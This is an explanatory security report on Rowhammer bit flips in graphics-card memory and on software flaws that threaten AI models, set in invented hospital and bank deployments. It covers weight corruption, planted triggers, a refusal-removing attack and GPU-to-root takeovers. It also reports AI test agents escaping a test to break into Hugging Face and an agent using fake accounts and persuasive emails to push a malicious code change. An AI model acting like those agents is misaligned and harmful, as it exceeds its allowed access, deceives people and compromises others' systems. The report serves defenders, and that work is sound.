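A weak memory cell always affects the same bit position within a 16-bit weight, because the software starts every such weight on an even-numbered byte. Moving the model in memory changes which weight the flip hits, but not which bit. Two of the four flips always landed on the top exponent bit and reduced all five models to between 0.02% and 0.12% accuracy. The often-quoted fall from 80% to 0.1% describes ResNet50, while the five models averaged 71% before the attack. The other two flips landed in the mantissa, and no model lost as much as 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

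These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about 30 minutes. The team moved the model a random distance in memory each time, and the average accuracy loss exceeded 99% after eight attempts. The attacker did not need to know any of the weights. An attacker must therefore choose bits carefully to damage an 8-bit model, but needs only a cell in the right position and a few tries against an FP16 model.

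The same experiment on 32-bit models did little damage, because none of the flips happened to hit a number's top exponent bit. Lin and colleagues expected a longer search to find a flip that did. GPUThor can now flip thousands of times as many bits, so operators should not rely on the same luck.

The attacker and the victim took turns on one card, as jobs do at the bank. Both used RAPIDS Memory Manager, which immediately gives freed memory to the next program that requests it. This let the attacker place part of the model on a weak memory cell. NVIDIA's standard allocator waits longer before reusing memory, and the team left that case for later work. How closely the experiment applies to the bank depends partly on which allocator its jobs use, which its engineers can check.

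### Collapse, a chosen error and a planted trigger

All the attacks described so far cause collapse, in which the model still produces outputs but they have little to do with the input. A targeted attack instead changes the output for inputs the attacker picks. Hong and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the model and can flip the exact bits needed could force an error on one chosen input with little loss of overall accuracy.

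A model with a backdoor works normally until an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern that the attacker designed. Attackers usually plant backdoors through the training data, but *Rowhammer-based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reported that a single bit flip is enough. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) lists that work among the attacks carried out with physical bit flips.

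The formula for a neuron shows how one flip could be enough. Suppose a neuron in the fraud model outputs nearly zero for ordinary payments, and a flip greatly increases the weight connecting it to the final score. The scores of ordinary payments would barely change, because the large weight is multiplied by a number near zero. A payment crafted to activate that neuron would get a very different score.

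A criminal would gain more from such a trigger than from a broken model. A fraudster can choose a payment's amount, time and merchant, so a pattern that lowers the fraud score could let through many payments on stolen cards. An attacker would gain less from a trigger at the hospital, because they would need some control over a patient's scan, or a copy of it in advance, and a radiologist would still read the image.

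Collapse is easy to notice if someone checks the model against known diagnoses, for example with a daily run on 200 scans. But overall accuracy on ordinary scans can stay high even when the model is broken. If 2% of the hospital's chest X-rays show a collapsed lung, a model that never flags one is still right about 98% of the time.

Infinite values inside the network can have the same effect, because they often lead to a NaN score, and computers treat any "greater than" test on NaN as false. Software that flags a scan when its score is above a threshold will not flag one with a NaN score, and bank software that blocks payments in the same way will approve any payment with a NaN score. A simple rule that rejects any score that is not an ordinary number would prevent this.

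A small targeted error would probably go undetected in the daily run. If flips made the model wrong on one extra scan in 1,000, a set of 200 scans would have only about an 18% chance of containing such a case, and staff might mistake a single miss for normal error. A planted trigger would not show up unless a test scan happened to contain the pattern.

### Language models: flips in the weights

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Attacks published since 2024 show that having billions of weights doesn't protect these models from flipped bits, although people had expected it to.

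In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked six quantized open models. Flipping one bit in a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, from 39.5% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing. Ruining a 4-bit version of Mistral 7B took 24 flips, and no 8-bit model needed more than 16. These counts are low for quantized weights because some signals inside a language model are far larger than the rest, so changing a weight that multiplies one of them has a large effect.

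The search ranks weights by their size and by the size of the signals they multiply, which avoids the computationally demanding gradient calculation. Almalky and colleagues say that the attacker needs to know only the model's architecture and can find the bits on a public copy, but they did not test a model that someone had privately retrained. They showed only that bits chosen with one set of questions also ruined the same public models on other tasks. They report no physical flips and did not check whether a memory chip could flip the chosen bits. They use a hospital as an example of a victim, but their tests used no medical data.

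Collapse in a language model usually produces nonsense, which users notice. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) aimed for a less noticeable attack. They made three models give chosen false answers to two questions, about the first US president and the highest mountain. Their search rewarded flips that made the false answer more likely and penalised those that harmed unrelated answers. It also excluded any flip that would push a weight outside the normal range of its layer.

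Between 3 and 14 flips were enough. Plausible false answers took fewer flips than absurd ones. Four flips made Qwen3-8B name William Henry Harrison as the first president and Chimborazo as the highest mountain, but it took 32 to make it give two invented names. The attack that produced invented names also did more damage elsewhere, as the model then scored 60% on a set of maths problems, compared with 81%.

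Guo and colleagues call the attack stealthy, but their main results don't include the models' scores before the attack. Qwen3-8B still solved 81% to 85% of the maths problems afterwards, so it clearly had not collapsed, though it may have lost some accuracy that the results don't show. The evidence for physical flips is also incomplete. The team found about 5.5 million weak bits in old DDR3 memory and describe how they would use them, but they report no success rate for real flips and did not limit the attack's search to those bits.

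There is stronger physical evidence for PrisonBreak, an attack that removes a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. It needs at most 25 bit flips, and Yamamoto and Matsuura report that its developers carried it out in a graphics card's memory.

### Flips in a language model's stored attention data

Besides the weights, memory holds the keys and values that a language model computes for each token as it reads a prompt. The model uses them to refer back to earlier text when it processes later tokens, so the serving software caches them to save the card from computing them again. If many requests start with the same instructions, vLLM, a widely used serving program, stores the keys and values for those instructions once, and every request reads the same copy. A bit flipped in that copy reaches all of those requests.

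Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated such flips in Qwen3-8B. They flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit of one BF16 number in the shared data, and repeated this at 30 random positions. The table shows the average effect of a mantissa flip on answers that were correct before the flip.

| Task | Answers that changed | Answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
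| Programming problems | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

Sign flips gave nearly the same results. A program can still work when its wording changes, but a trivia answer usually becomes a different answer. The programming figure is uncertain because all the harm occurred in four problems.

At these rates, for every 10,000 requests the model would otherwise answer correctly, it gets about 30 wrong if they are programming or trivia and about 380 wrong if they are the hard questions. Part of the larger figure is noise, because processing the hard questions in different groups made 1.5% of the answers wrong without any attack. A simple format check would have caught nearly half of the harmed answers to the hard questions, because they lacked a required closing tag.

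Most of the remaining wrong answers would be hard to trace, because they fell almost entirely on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway when asked repeatedly. On trivia, 11% of the questions accounted for all the harm. The wrong answers would look like mistakes the model already makes, so Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the cached data itself.

They also instructed the model to refuse medical advice and sent it 100 borderline requests. With 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, at least one reply began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim, such as blaming a stiff neck on a pillow. All of these replies were to the same two requests, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible but gives no useful estimate of how often it would happen.

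GPUHammer flipped the bit in memory that serves as the top mantissa bit in BF16, but not the sign bit. Nobody has shown a physical flip in a long-lived shared cache. CacheTrap, which plants a trigger through a single request's cache, comes closest, but accounts differ on how it tested the physical flip. Yamamoto and Matsuura say CacheTrap validated the attack with a real flip on an A6000. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) say in *BlockJack* that CacheTrap reproduced GPUHammer's flips separately from the attack on the model.

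BlockJack targets the table that records which block of cached data belongs to which request. If a bit flip changes an entry, the model reads part of another user's conversation as though it belonged to the current one. In one example, a user who asked about flu received advice on another user's lung cancer. All seven models that Wang and colleagues tested leaked information in this way.

The reverse attack feeds the attacker's text into the victim's answer. Wang and colleagues built 248 medical scenarios from real patient messages and paired each with an attacker's message. When a patient described crushing chest pain and a numb arm, the unaltered model advised immediate care. After the redirection, it responded to the attacker's description of mild pain after food and stress, and suggested a routine consultation. Other language models graded the replies. Depending on the model and the grader,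 between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered replies recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the patient's question.

Wang and colleagues obtained those percentages by emulating the faults in software on an RTX 4090, a card on which GPUThor produced no flips. They also report causing both the leak and the altered answer with physical Rowhammer attacks. vLLM's developers confirmed the flaw in September 2026 and proposed a patch. In April they had declined Yamamoto and Matsuura's report of flips in the cached values as implausible in current deployments.

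None of these experiments used a chest X-ray classifier or a card-fraud model. Number formats work the same way in any network, so a flip that makes a weight huge could harm both invented deployments. The flip counts and failure rates depend on the model and the task, so they would have to be measured again. The cache attacks affect neither deployment, but they would matter if the hospital added a chatbot for patients.

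### From a simulated flip to a real one

Unlike a simulated attack, which can flip any bit, a real one can flip only bits stored in weak cells. If ECC is off, this is no longer much of an obstacle to making a model collapse. On memory like the A6000's, the 2026 attack could flip about 11,000 bits of the scan-triage model. One bit in 32 is a top exponent bit, which leaves about 340. If half of those cells flip from 0 to 1 and half of the weights are positive, roughly 85 single flips could each wreck the model. At the 2025 rate, the whole model would have covered only one or two weak cells, and an attacker would have had about a 1% chance of finding such a flip without moving the model in memory.

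Flipping one particular bit is much harder. Only about one bit in 75,000 can flip, and perhaps half of those flip in the wanted direction. If an attacker can move the model only in whole 2-megabyte pages, a 48-gigabyte card has 24,576 places for the page that contains the bit. The chance that at least one of them puts the bit on a suitable cell is about 15%. Mapping all the weak cells on the card would take about a year at the GPUThor team's pace of one day per bank. Attackers can improve their odds by starting with known weak cells and looking for useful bits that could be stored in them, as DeepHammer did, or by exploiting a memory manager that places data in smaller units.

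ECC matters more than any of these factors because it corrects single flips scattered through the model, which the weight attacks described here rely on. The rare triple flip that gets past ECC would fall within one protected word, probably eight FP16 weights, and the attacker would have little choice about which weights they were.

An attacker who obtains a usable flip may have a better target than the weights. Corrupting a page table can give the attacker access to the rest of the card's memory, and they can then write any value to any weight, even if the memory cells that store it aren't prone to flipping. Altering library code on the host's processor can also make the model's answers wrong without changing any weights.

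## Work out whether a flipped bit can give away the whole machine

A bit flip in a page table changes which memory a program can read and write, whereas a flip in a weight changes only one number in one model. In 2026, three research teams used page-table flips to get from an ordinary program on a graphics card into the host computer's main memory, in attacks named GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach. GPUBreach went furthest, gaining root even with the IOMMU on, but this also required bugs in NVIDIA's driver that a software update could fix.

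### Why one flip can be enough

Each page-table entry holds the number of a physical page in binary, so each bit represents a fixed distance in memory. If an entry refers to the page at 64 megabytes and the bit representing 16 megabytes flips from 0 to 1, the entry then refers to the page at 80 megabytes, which may belong to someone else. The card allows the access because the page table is its only record of what the program may use.

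A random page is rarely useful to the attacker because it may be empty or hold a fragment of another program's data. In GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, the attacker therefore arranges for the altered entry to point to another of the attacking program's own page tables. The program can then edit that table as if it were ordinary data, and by rewriting its entries it can reach any page on the card without more flips. GeForge gets the same result one level higher, in the directory the card uses to find each page table.

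NVIDIA's driver normally keeps page tables away from program data, which should prevent this because hammering a row affects only nearby rows. But the area reserved for page tables is limited. When it fills up, the driver takes more space from the pool used for program data, so page tables and program data can end up next to each other.

Not every flip is usable. In GDDRHammer's setting, 16 of an entry's 128 bits (12.5%) move the target by a useful distance. The flip must also be far enough from the rows the attacker hammers, because the driver never puts page tables and program data in the same 2-megabyte page. Hu and colleagues calculated that at least 4.7% of flips would meet both conditions, and measured 9.2%. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues could use 9 of the 34 flips they found; entries there were smaller, and a larger share of their bits was useful.

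These shares are small, but the attacker needs only one usable flip. Even at the 2025 rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, a 48-gigabyte card would contain about 70 usable flips if 9.2% were usable, as in GDDRHammer. The chance that an attacker could flip one particular bit of the scan-triage model was only about 15%, even at the far higher GPUThor rate. A low flip rate therefore protects a model from a precise change much better than it protects the machine from a takeover, where it mostly makes the attacker search for longer. GPUBreach took about 21 hours to find nine usable flips across six memory banks.

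### GDDRHammer and GeForge: all of main memory, with the IOMMU off

An attacker who can rewrite page-table entries can also change the flag that marks whether a page is on the card or in the host's main memory. The card will then read and write main memory for the attacking program. If no IOMMU limits the card, it can reach all of that memory, including the operating system's record of which user each program belongs to. Changing that record is enough to become root.

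In 100 trials of GDDRHammer on an RTX A6000, Hu and colleagues' program took an average of 63.2 seconds to flip the bit and reach main memory, where it read and overwrote another program's secret value. The team had already searched the card for a suitable flip. The victim program also printed the location of its secret so that the team could check the result, whereas a real attacker would have to search for it.

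The team also surveyed 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations and found nearly all the A6000s vulnerable. On 16 of them, the attack produced an average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte, equivalent to the 129 flips per bank that TechRadar reported. Rates ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, a 17-fold difference between cards of the same model, so a published rate is only a rough guide to any particular card. The difference hardly matters for a takeover, because even the most resistant of these cards would have about 1,000 usable flips if the rest of its memory resembled the banks tested.

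In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues extended the problem to the RTX 3060, a common consumer desktop card. They found more than 1,100 bit flips and report gaining root access to the host. A hospital or bank is unlikely to buy this card for a production service, but a researcher's desktop may well contain one.

Both attacks ran with the IOMMU off. Schneier (2026) says in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that this is the default setting in the BIOS, which controls the hardware before the operating system starts. This may help explain why the GPUThor team observed that the IOMMU is often off, although AMD says Linux enables it, since Linux cannot use an IOMMU that the BIOS has disabled.

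| Attack | Cards with physical flips | What the flip changes | Access to the host | IOMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Page table | Reads and writes all main memory | Must be off |
| GeForge | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | Page directory | Root | Must be off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Page table | Root | Can be on |

### What GPUBreach did to other programs on the card

An attacker who controls the card's page tables can do serious harm without touching the host. Lin and colleagues took over the memory of an A6000 in 17 seconds on average, once they had found a usable flip. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) says the entire compromise takes under 20 seconds, but in the paper that time covers only taking control of the card. Lin and colleagues then tried three attacks on other programs that took turns with theirs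 on the card, as jobs do at the bank.

The attack first targeted secret keys in NVIDIA's cuPQC, a library for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A key was in the graphics card's memory for about 0.6 milliseconds during each key exchange, but copying the whole memory took more than 10 seconds, so the attacking program had to predict where the key would appear. It narrowed the search to about 100 memory pages and read a few of them each time the victim ran. It recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 exchanges.

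At 4.4% per exchange, an attacker who watched 50 exchanges would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one key, assuming attempts succeed independently. But if the program makes a new key for each session, most sessions would stay secret. The attacked program was an NVIDIA example, not a working bank service. Neither of the invented deployments encrypts data on its graphics card, so this result matters to them mainly as evidence that even very short-lived data is exposed.

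Weights are much easier to steal because they stay in place for as long as the service runs. Lin and colleagues copied the weights of language models with about 7 billion parameters, roughly 16 gigabytes each, in about a minute and a half. At that speed, copying the scan-triage model's 100 megabytes would take about half a second.

They identified the family that a privately retrained model came from by comparing simple statistics from each layer, such as the average weight, with those of known public models. Every model matched its own family best, although the Mistral models also scored 0.94 out of 1 against the Llama 2 reference. With only four families to choose from, the test is better evidence that the copied data was intact than that the method could identify any model. They did not rebuild a working model, but someone who knew how the serving software lays out a model should be able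 to do so. A fraudster with a working copy of the bank's model could try out payments against it in private.

In the third experiment, the team left the weights unchanged and altered cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for the matrix arithmetic that most neural networks depend on. The library's code is also in the card's memory while it runs. The team replaced a single branch instruction, which decides which code runs next, with one that does nothing.

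| Model | Change in run time | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | −6.6% | 80% | 0.1% |
| DenseNet161 | −2.9% | 77% | 0.1% |
| VGG16 | −4.3% | 72% | 0.1% |
| InceptionV3 | −6.6% | 70% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | +1.3% | 57% | 0.1% |

In 24 hours, 1,000 random attempts found no instruction that ruined all the models. A systematic search of 5,436 candidates then found one in less than two hours. The search used only AlexNet, but the instruction it found also ruined the other four models. The search ran offline on the attacker's own copy, so the attacker needs to know which software versions the victim uses.

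Anyone who ran a few test images with known answers would see that the model had collapsed, though the cause would be hard to trace. Lin and colleagues call the attack stealthy, and University of Toronto Mississauga calls it "all but undetectable". Those descriptions are fair for the code, which users of the card cannot normally inspect. A checksum of the weights would not catch the attack either, because the weights are unchanged. The team did not try for a smaller error that would survive a check with test images, although an attacker who can write anywhere in the card's memory could.

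The conference reviewers, whose comments appear at the end of the paper, considered the key theft and the damaged models less important than the control of memory that made them possible. They are right that an attacker with full read and write access can do both. The experiments are still useful to a bank because they show how long each kind of theft takes and how often it fails.

### How GPUBreach got past the IOMMU

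With the IOMMU on, even a fully compromised card can reach only the areas of main memory where the driver exchanges messages with the card's management processor. Ordinary programs cannot write there, and NVIDIA's developers appear to have assumed that any message that arrived there was genuine.

GPUBreach breaks that assumption. Once the attacking program controls the card's page tables, it can overwrite messages in the shared area before the driver reads them. One type of message includes its own length, and the driver copied that much data without checking whether it would fit. A false length made the driver write past the end of the space it had set aside and over its own internal data. The team used the corrupted data to change a few bytes in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which gave their program root access.

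This is an ordinary and very old type of software bug. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* (2026) likewise says the last stage exploits memory-safety bugs in the driver, which let code read or write outside its allotted memory. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used values from the card without checking them. In some of these places, the developers had included a check only in test versions of the driver.

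So the most serious of the three attacks needed both a hardware fault and software bugs. With the IOMMU on, the bit flip gave control of the card but not of the host. Taking over the host also required bugs in the driver, which an ordinary program couldn't trigger without the bit flip because it had no way to forge the messages. A developer who found those bugs before 2026 might reasonably have put off fixing them, reasoning that only a trusted component could trigger them.

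A hospital or bank therefore gains little by treating memory attacks and software security as separate spending decisions. NVIDIA can fix the driver in a normal update, but nobody can repair the memory chips in a card that is already in use. If the driver checked its inputs and the IOMMU restricted the card, this route from the card to root would close. The attacker would still control the card's own memory, and so could still steal the weights and alter the library. Checking the driver's inputs would also guard against anyone who took control of the card another way, such as through a driver flaw that needs no bit flip.

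### Whether NVIDIA has fixed the driver

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and later told Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer security notice. The University of Toronto Mississauga repeated this in June 2026 and mentioned no patch. The root exploit worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05.

There is no clear public evidence of a fix since then, and a few signs suggest that the flaws remained open for some time. The same group reused GPUBreach's IOMMU bypass in GPUThor, which Lin and colleagues disclosed to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026. The driver they used must still have had the flaws, though it may not have been the latest version. In late August 2026, NVIDIA's public list of people credited with reporting numbered security flaws did not include the GPUBreach team. This is weak evidence, since NVIDIA could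 have fixed the code without numbering the flaws or crediting anyone.

NVIDIA's August 2026 notice about GPUThor, as summarised by OSG, recommends ECC together with the IOMMU and says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. That is too optimistic for a machine whose driver still has the flaws that GPUBreach exploits, because GPUBreach was built to work within the limits the IOMMU sets. Switching the IOMMU on is still worthwhile because it stops GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host, so an attacker must also find a driver bug.

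The newest driver may not contain the fix. An operator should ask NVIDIA, or the vendor of the triage workstation, whether the driver checks the lengths and positions it receives from the card, and since which version. A general assurance that the system is fully patched does not answer this. Because the team found so many unchecked values, a fix for the one message used in the demonstration might leave others open to attack.

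### Which machines fit the published attack

GPUBreach needed ECC to be off, and only GPUThor has since taken over a machine with ECC on. But ECC is often off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default, probably because ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%.

The team carried out the whole attack, from physical flip to root, on a single A6000. They also tested the later stages on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, simulating the bit flips because neither card's memory produced any. Those tests show that the software weaknesses are not specific to the A6000, but not that an attacker could take over an L4. The conference reviewers listed the use of a single card among their concerns.

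To use GPUBreach, an attacker must run code on the card and learn where the kernel keeps certain data, which Lin and colleagues assumed was possible by other known methods. The attack also relies on unified memory, which moves data between the card and main memory automatically. Most shared systems offer unified memory, but some virtual-machine setups switch it off, and the attack does not work there. The team had not tested whether MIG partitions would stop the attack.

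The attack also leaves visible signs. It first fills the card's memory, so other jobs on the card may slow down or fail to allocate memory. After the takeover, the card needs a reset before it works again. An administrator could easily mistake this for an ordinary driver crash, but on a shared machine it is worth checking who was running what at the time.

In the hospital example, the vendor said the workstation had an RTX A4000 with ECC off and the IOMMU on. GPUBreach targets this combination of settings, and GPUThor has since shown that bits in the A4000's memory flip readily. An intruder using a support engineer's stolen account would probably have administrator rights already and so would not need Rowhammer. The takeover matters more if malicious code arrives in a downloaded package and runs under a restricted account.

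The bank has more to lose from the same attack, because its contractors have ordinary accounts inside containers that are supposed to keep them away from the fraud model and its data. An attacker with root on the host can bypass those limits for every container on the machine, including those that never use the graphics card. For its Ampere workstation cards, the bank therefore needs to know the flip rate less urgently than whether ECC is on, whether the IOMMU is restricting the card, and which jobs run beside those of people it does not fully trust.

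## Assess the software and system routes to the same harm

An intruder who wants a hospital's scans or a bank's fraud model can usually get them more easily than by flipping bits in memory. A stolen password, an unpatched server or a malicious container can give the same access, whatever memory the graphics card uses. Defenders can repair software, unlike memory chips, but how much this helps depends on how fast the hospital or bank installs the patches. AI models that find and exploit flaws by themselves are shortening the time they have to do so.

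### Stolen accounts and exposed services

Someone who logs in with an employee's password needs no software flaw. On the triage workstation, a support engineer's account could be enough to copy scans, replace the model file or wipe the disk. An exposed service, such as a remote-access tool left open to the internet, gives strangers a similar way in.

Most intrusions start in these ordinary ways. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports a finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote service. The figure covers computer systems in general, but it applies here because the workstation and the bank's cluster use the same networks and staff accounts as everything else.

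In July 2026, AI agents that had got out of a test at OpenAI found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Each allowed its holder to change files. Hugging Face's users, not its employees, had left the credentials in public view. Such a leak has no severity score or patch, so the remedy is to revoke the credentials.

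### Flaws in the serving software

An inference server accepts requests over a network, so a flaw in it can let in anyone who can send it a request. Security organisations score the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, and call a score of 9 or more critical.

The bank might run its fraud model on Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's software for serving models. In May 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw that let attackers bypass Triton's login. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 9.8, because an attacker without an account could run code, read or alter data, or stop the service. Version 26.03 or later fixes it, according to NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026). NVIDIA numbers these releases by year and month, so the fixed version was probably available weeks before the bulletin, and a bank that installed each release promptly would have been protected before the flaw became public.

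A Rowhammer attacker at the bank has to run code on the same card as the fraud model. An attacker using the Triton flaw could work from a contractor's laptop, provided it could reach the server over the network. Moving the model to a card with HBM would not prevent the Triton attack.

AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) lists five more Triton flaws that NVIDIA fixed in August. Three could stop the service and two could let an attacker run code. The most severe has a score of 9.8 in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47627* (2026), although its description mentions only denial of service. Under the standard formula, a flaw that is just as easy to reach but only stops the service scores 7.5, so either the description is incomplete or the score is too high. AhnLab gives 26.06 as the fixed version, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's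 *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) lists only versions before 26.05 as affected, so 26.06 is the safer choice.

A low score can mislead too. Another Triton flaw, in a plugin, let a user read or change files outside the folder where the server keeps its models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47487* (2026) scores it at only 4.4. If the bank kept its fraud threshold in one of those files, a small change could let payments on stolen cards through for weeks.

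The hospital has reason to ask its vendor separately about image handling. heise online's *AI Tools* reports that a flaw in DALI, NVIDIA's library for loading and processing images, could let malicious code onto a machine. Nobody had reported attacks at the time, but administrators had no clear way to tell whether a computer had already been attacked.

A flaw in the serving program vLLM caused it to respond to a damaged image with an error message containing an address from the server's memory. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that attackers have to guess where it is. According to the US vulnerability database NVD, the leaked address cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. An attacker could combine this leak with a second flaw, in a media decoder, to run commands on the server.

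Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* gives the combination a score of 9.8, and version 0.14.1 fixes it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), a default vLLM server does not require a login, so an attacker may need only to be able to send it a request. Neither invented deployment uses vLLM, but a hospital chatbot that accepts patients' photographs might. Although the attack arrives as an input, it belongs with the software attacks because it makes the decoder malfunction and does not depend on how the model interprets the input.

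### Model files that run code

Some downloaded models include Python code that defines the network's structure, along with the weights. The serving software runs this code when it loads the model. A malicious author can therefore run a program on the server without having an account there, if someone at the hospital or bank loads the model.

vLLM has a setting that is supposed to block such code unless the operator allows it. In January 2026, OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) recorded that vLLM could run the code at startup without checking the setting. The flaw scored 8.8, slightly below the critical level, because the attack depends on a person loading the model. Once the code runs, it can copy the requests, change the answers or shut the server down.

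An operator who installed version 0.14.1 in February to fix the image flaw still had two other flaws, which were reported later. Rapid7 describes the first, in which the code for two families of models ignored the operator's refusal. It resulted from an incomplete fix of two earlier flaws and also scored 8.8. NVD (2026) recorded the second in June 2026. It worked when the server ran Python in a mode that skips certain checks. Version 0.22.0 fixed the second flaw.

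The bank faces more of this risk than the hospital because its data scientists may try several downloaded models in a week, while the hospital's triage workstation should load only the vendor's model.

### Container escapes through graphics tooling

A container escape lets code inside one of the bank's containers reach the host machine. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs a setup program with root privileges on the host to let a container use a graphics card. In affected versions, a container could supply settings that made this program run the attacker's code.

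Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* rates the flaw's severity at 9.0. To exploit it, an attacker had to start a container from a malicious image (the packaged files used to start a container), or get someone else to do so. The attacker then had root access to the host, including the data and models of every other user on the machine. NVIDIA lists disclosure, tampering and denial of service among the possible effects (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

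GPUBreach also gains root access, but only after hours of searching a vulnerable card for weak memory cells. Wiz's demonstration needed a three-line container definition. Neither ECC nor dividing the card into hardware partitions would have stopped Wiz's attack, because the fault was in a program on the host.

The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later. Toolkit version 1.17.8 fixes it. For machines that could not be updated immediately, NVIDIA also offered a setting that turns off the vulnerable feature.

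Wiz concludes that old-fashioned infrastructure flaws threaten AI systems more immediately than AI-specific attacks do. The company sells cloud security and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it had also found a similar escape in the same toolkit the year before. Its warning against relying on containers alone applies directly to the bank.

### Poisoned packages and leftover data

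A training script may install dozens of packages maintained by outside developers. If an attacker gets malicious code into one of them, the code runs with the permissions of every job that installs the package, without the attacker having to break into the hospital or bank. The code can steal data, alter results or stop the service.

An incident in July 2026 shows how such an attack might start. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says it was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs across seven models. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to solve its challenge through a real open-source project. According to the institute's report, which the software developer Willison quotes, the agent created a GitHub account and proposed a malicious change to the project's code. It then created a second account, posing as another person, to endorse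 the change, and sent targeted emails to win people over.

This was an attempted attack, and no hospital or bank is known to have been compromised. It has no severity score, and no patch would have prevented it because it relied on persuading a maintainer.

Leftover data is a narrower problem. A program using a graphics processor's memory may be able to read what the previous program left there. In the best-known example, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a vulnerability called LeftoverLocals in January 2024. It affected some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm processors and allowed one program to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user. NVIDIA's cards were not affected. As with Rowhammer, the attacker had to run code on the same processor, but could only read data. The driver or the processor's own software can prevent this by clearing the memory between programs.

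### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face combined several of these routes. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Some of the agents got onto the internet and looked for ways to pass the test, which led them to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines. From there, they took control of the underlying host, collected credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. OpenAI later reported that its agents had run code on dozens of servers, gained root on one and obtained limited private data.

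On 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, and that it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It was still assessing the damage at the time, and OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack four days later. The agents had held credentials with write access, so tampering may have been possible, but neither company reports an altered model, and the confirmed harm was disclosure.

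OpenAI describes two of the flaws its agents used at Hugging Face as zero-days, meaning the developers did not yet know about them, so patching quickly could not have kept the agents out. Hugging Face later fixed the flaws, but it also had to rebuild machines and revoke credentials, because a patch does not remove an intruder or invalidate stolen credentials.

### What has happened to hospitals and banks

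Hospitals have suffered much larger disruptions than a fault in one triage tool could cause. The table covers three attacks from 2026, as reported in KIOS's *Mississippi health system shuts down clinics statewide after ransomware attack* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *University of Mississippi Medical Center Still Offline After Ransomware Attack*, Hughes's *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare*, and Help Net Security's *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack* (2026).

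| Health system | Start | Effect on care | Length of disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Mississippi Medical Center | 19 February | Closed 35 clinics; cancelled chemotherapy, elective procedures and imaging appointments | Clinics stayed closed until at least 24 February |
| Signature Healthcare, Massachusetts | 6 April | Diverted ambulances; pharmacies could not fill prescriptions; laboratory work slowed | Expected to use paper records for two more weeks |
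| University of New Mexico | 26 October | Diverted ambulances; cancelled all clinic appointments that day | Planned to reopen clinics the next day |

These figures come from the hospitals' own statements and press reports. They cover closures and cancellations, so they don't measure how many patients were harmed. Some of the attackers' claims are also unproven. The group behind the New Mexico attack says it compromised 36,000 machines, but Help Net Security describes this as unconfirmed.

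None of the accounts mentions an attack on an AI model, but a triage model could still have stopped working in each case. In New Mexico, managers told staff to shut down and unplug their computers about 40 minutes after detecting the intrusion. In Mississippi, the medical center took all its network systems offline as a precaution, and many patients lost their imaging appointments, so even a working model would have had no scans from them to prioritise.

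By comparison, if repeated GPUThor crashes stopped the invented hospital's triage card, some urgent cases would wait longer, but the clinics would stay open.

Banks can lose service when a supplier is attacked. In July 2024, ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which runs systems for small banks in India. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) cut the company off from its retail payment network to contain the attack, and about 300 banks lost access to payment services until NPCI restored the connection on 1 August. The failure was in ordinary banking systems, so a bank in this position may have no payments to check for fraud even though its fraud model is intact.

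The lack of a model in these cases does not prove that the invented bank's model is safe. Criminals who want a ransom have little reason to tamper with a fraud score, but fraudsters do.
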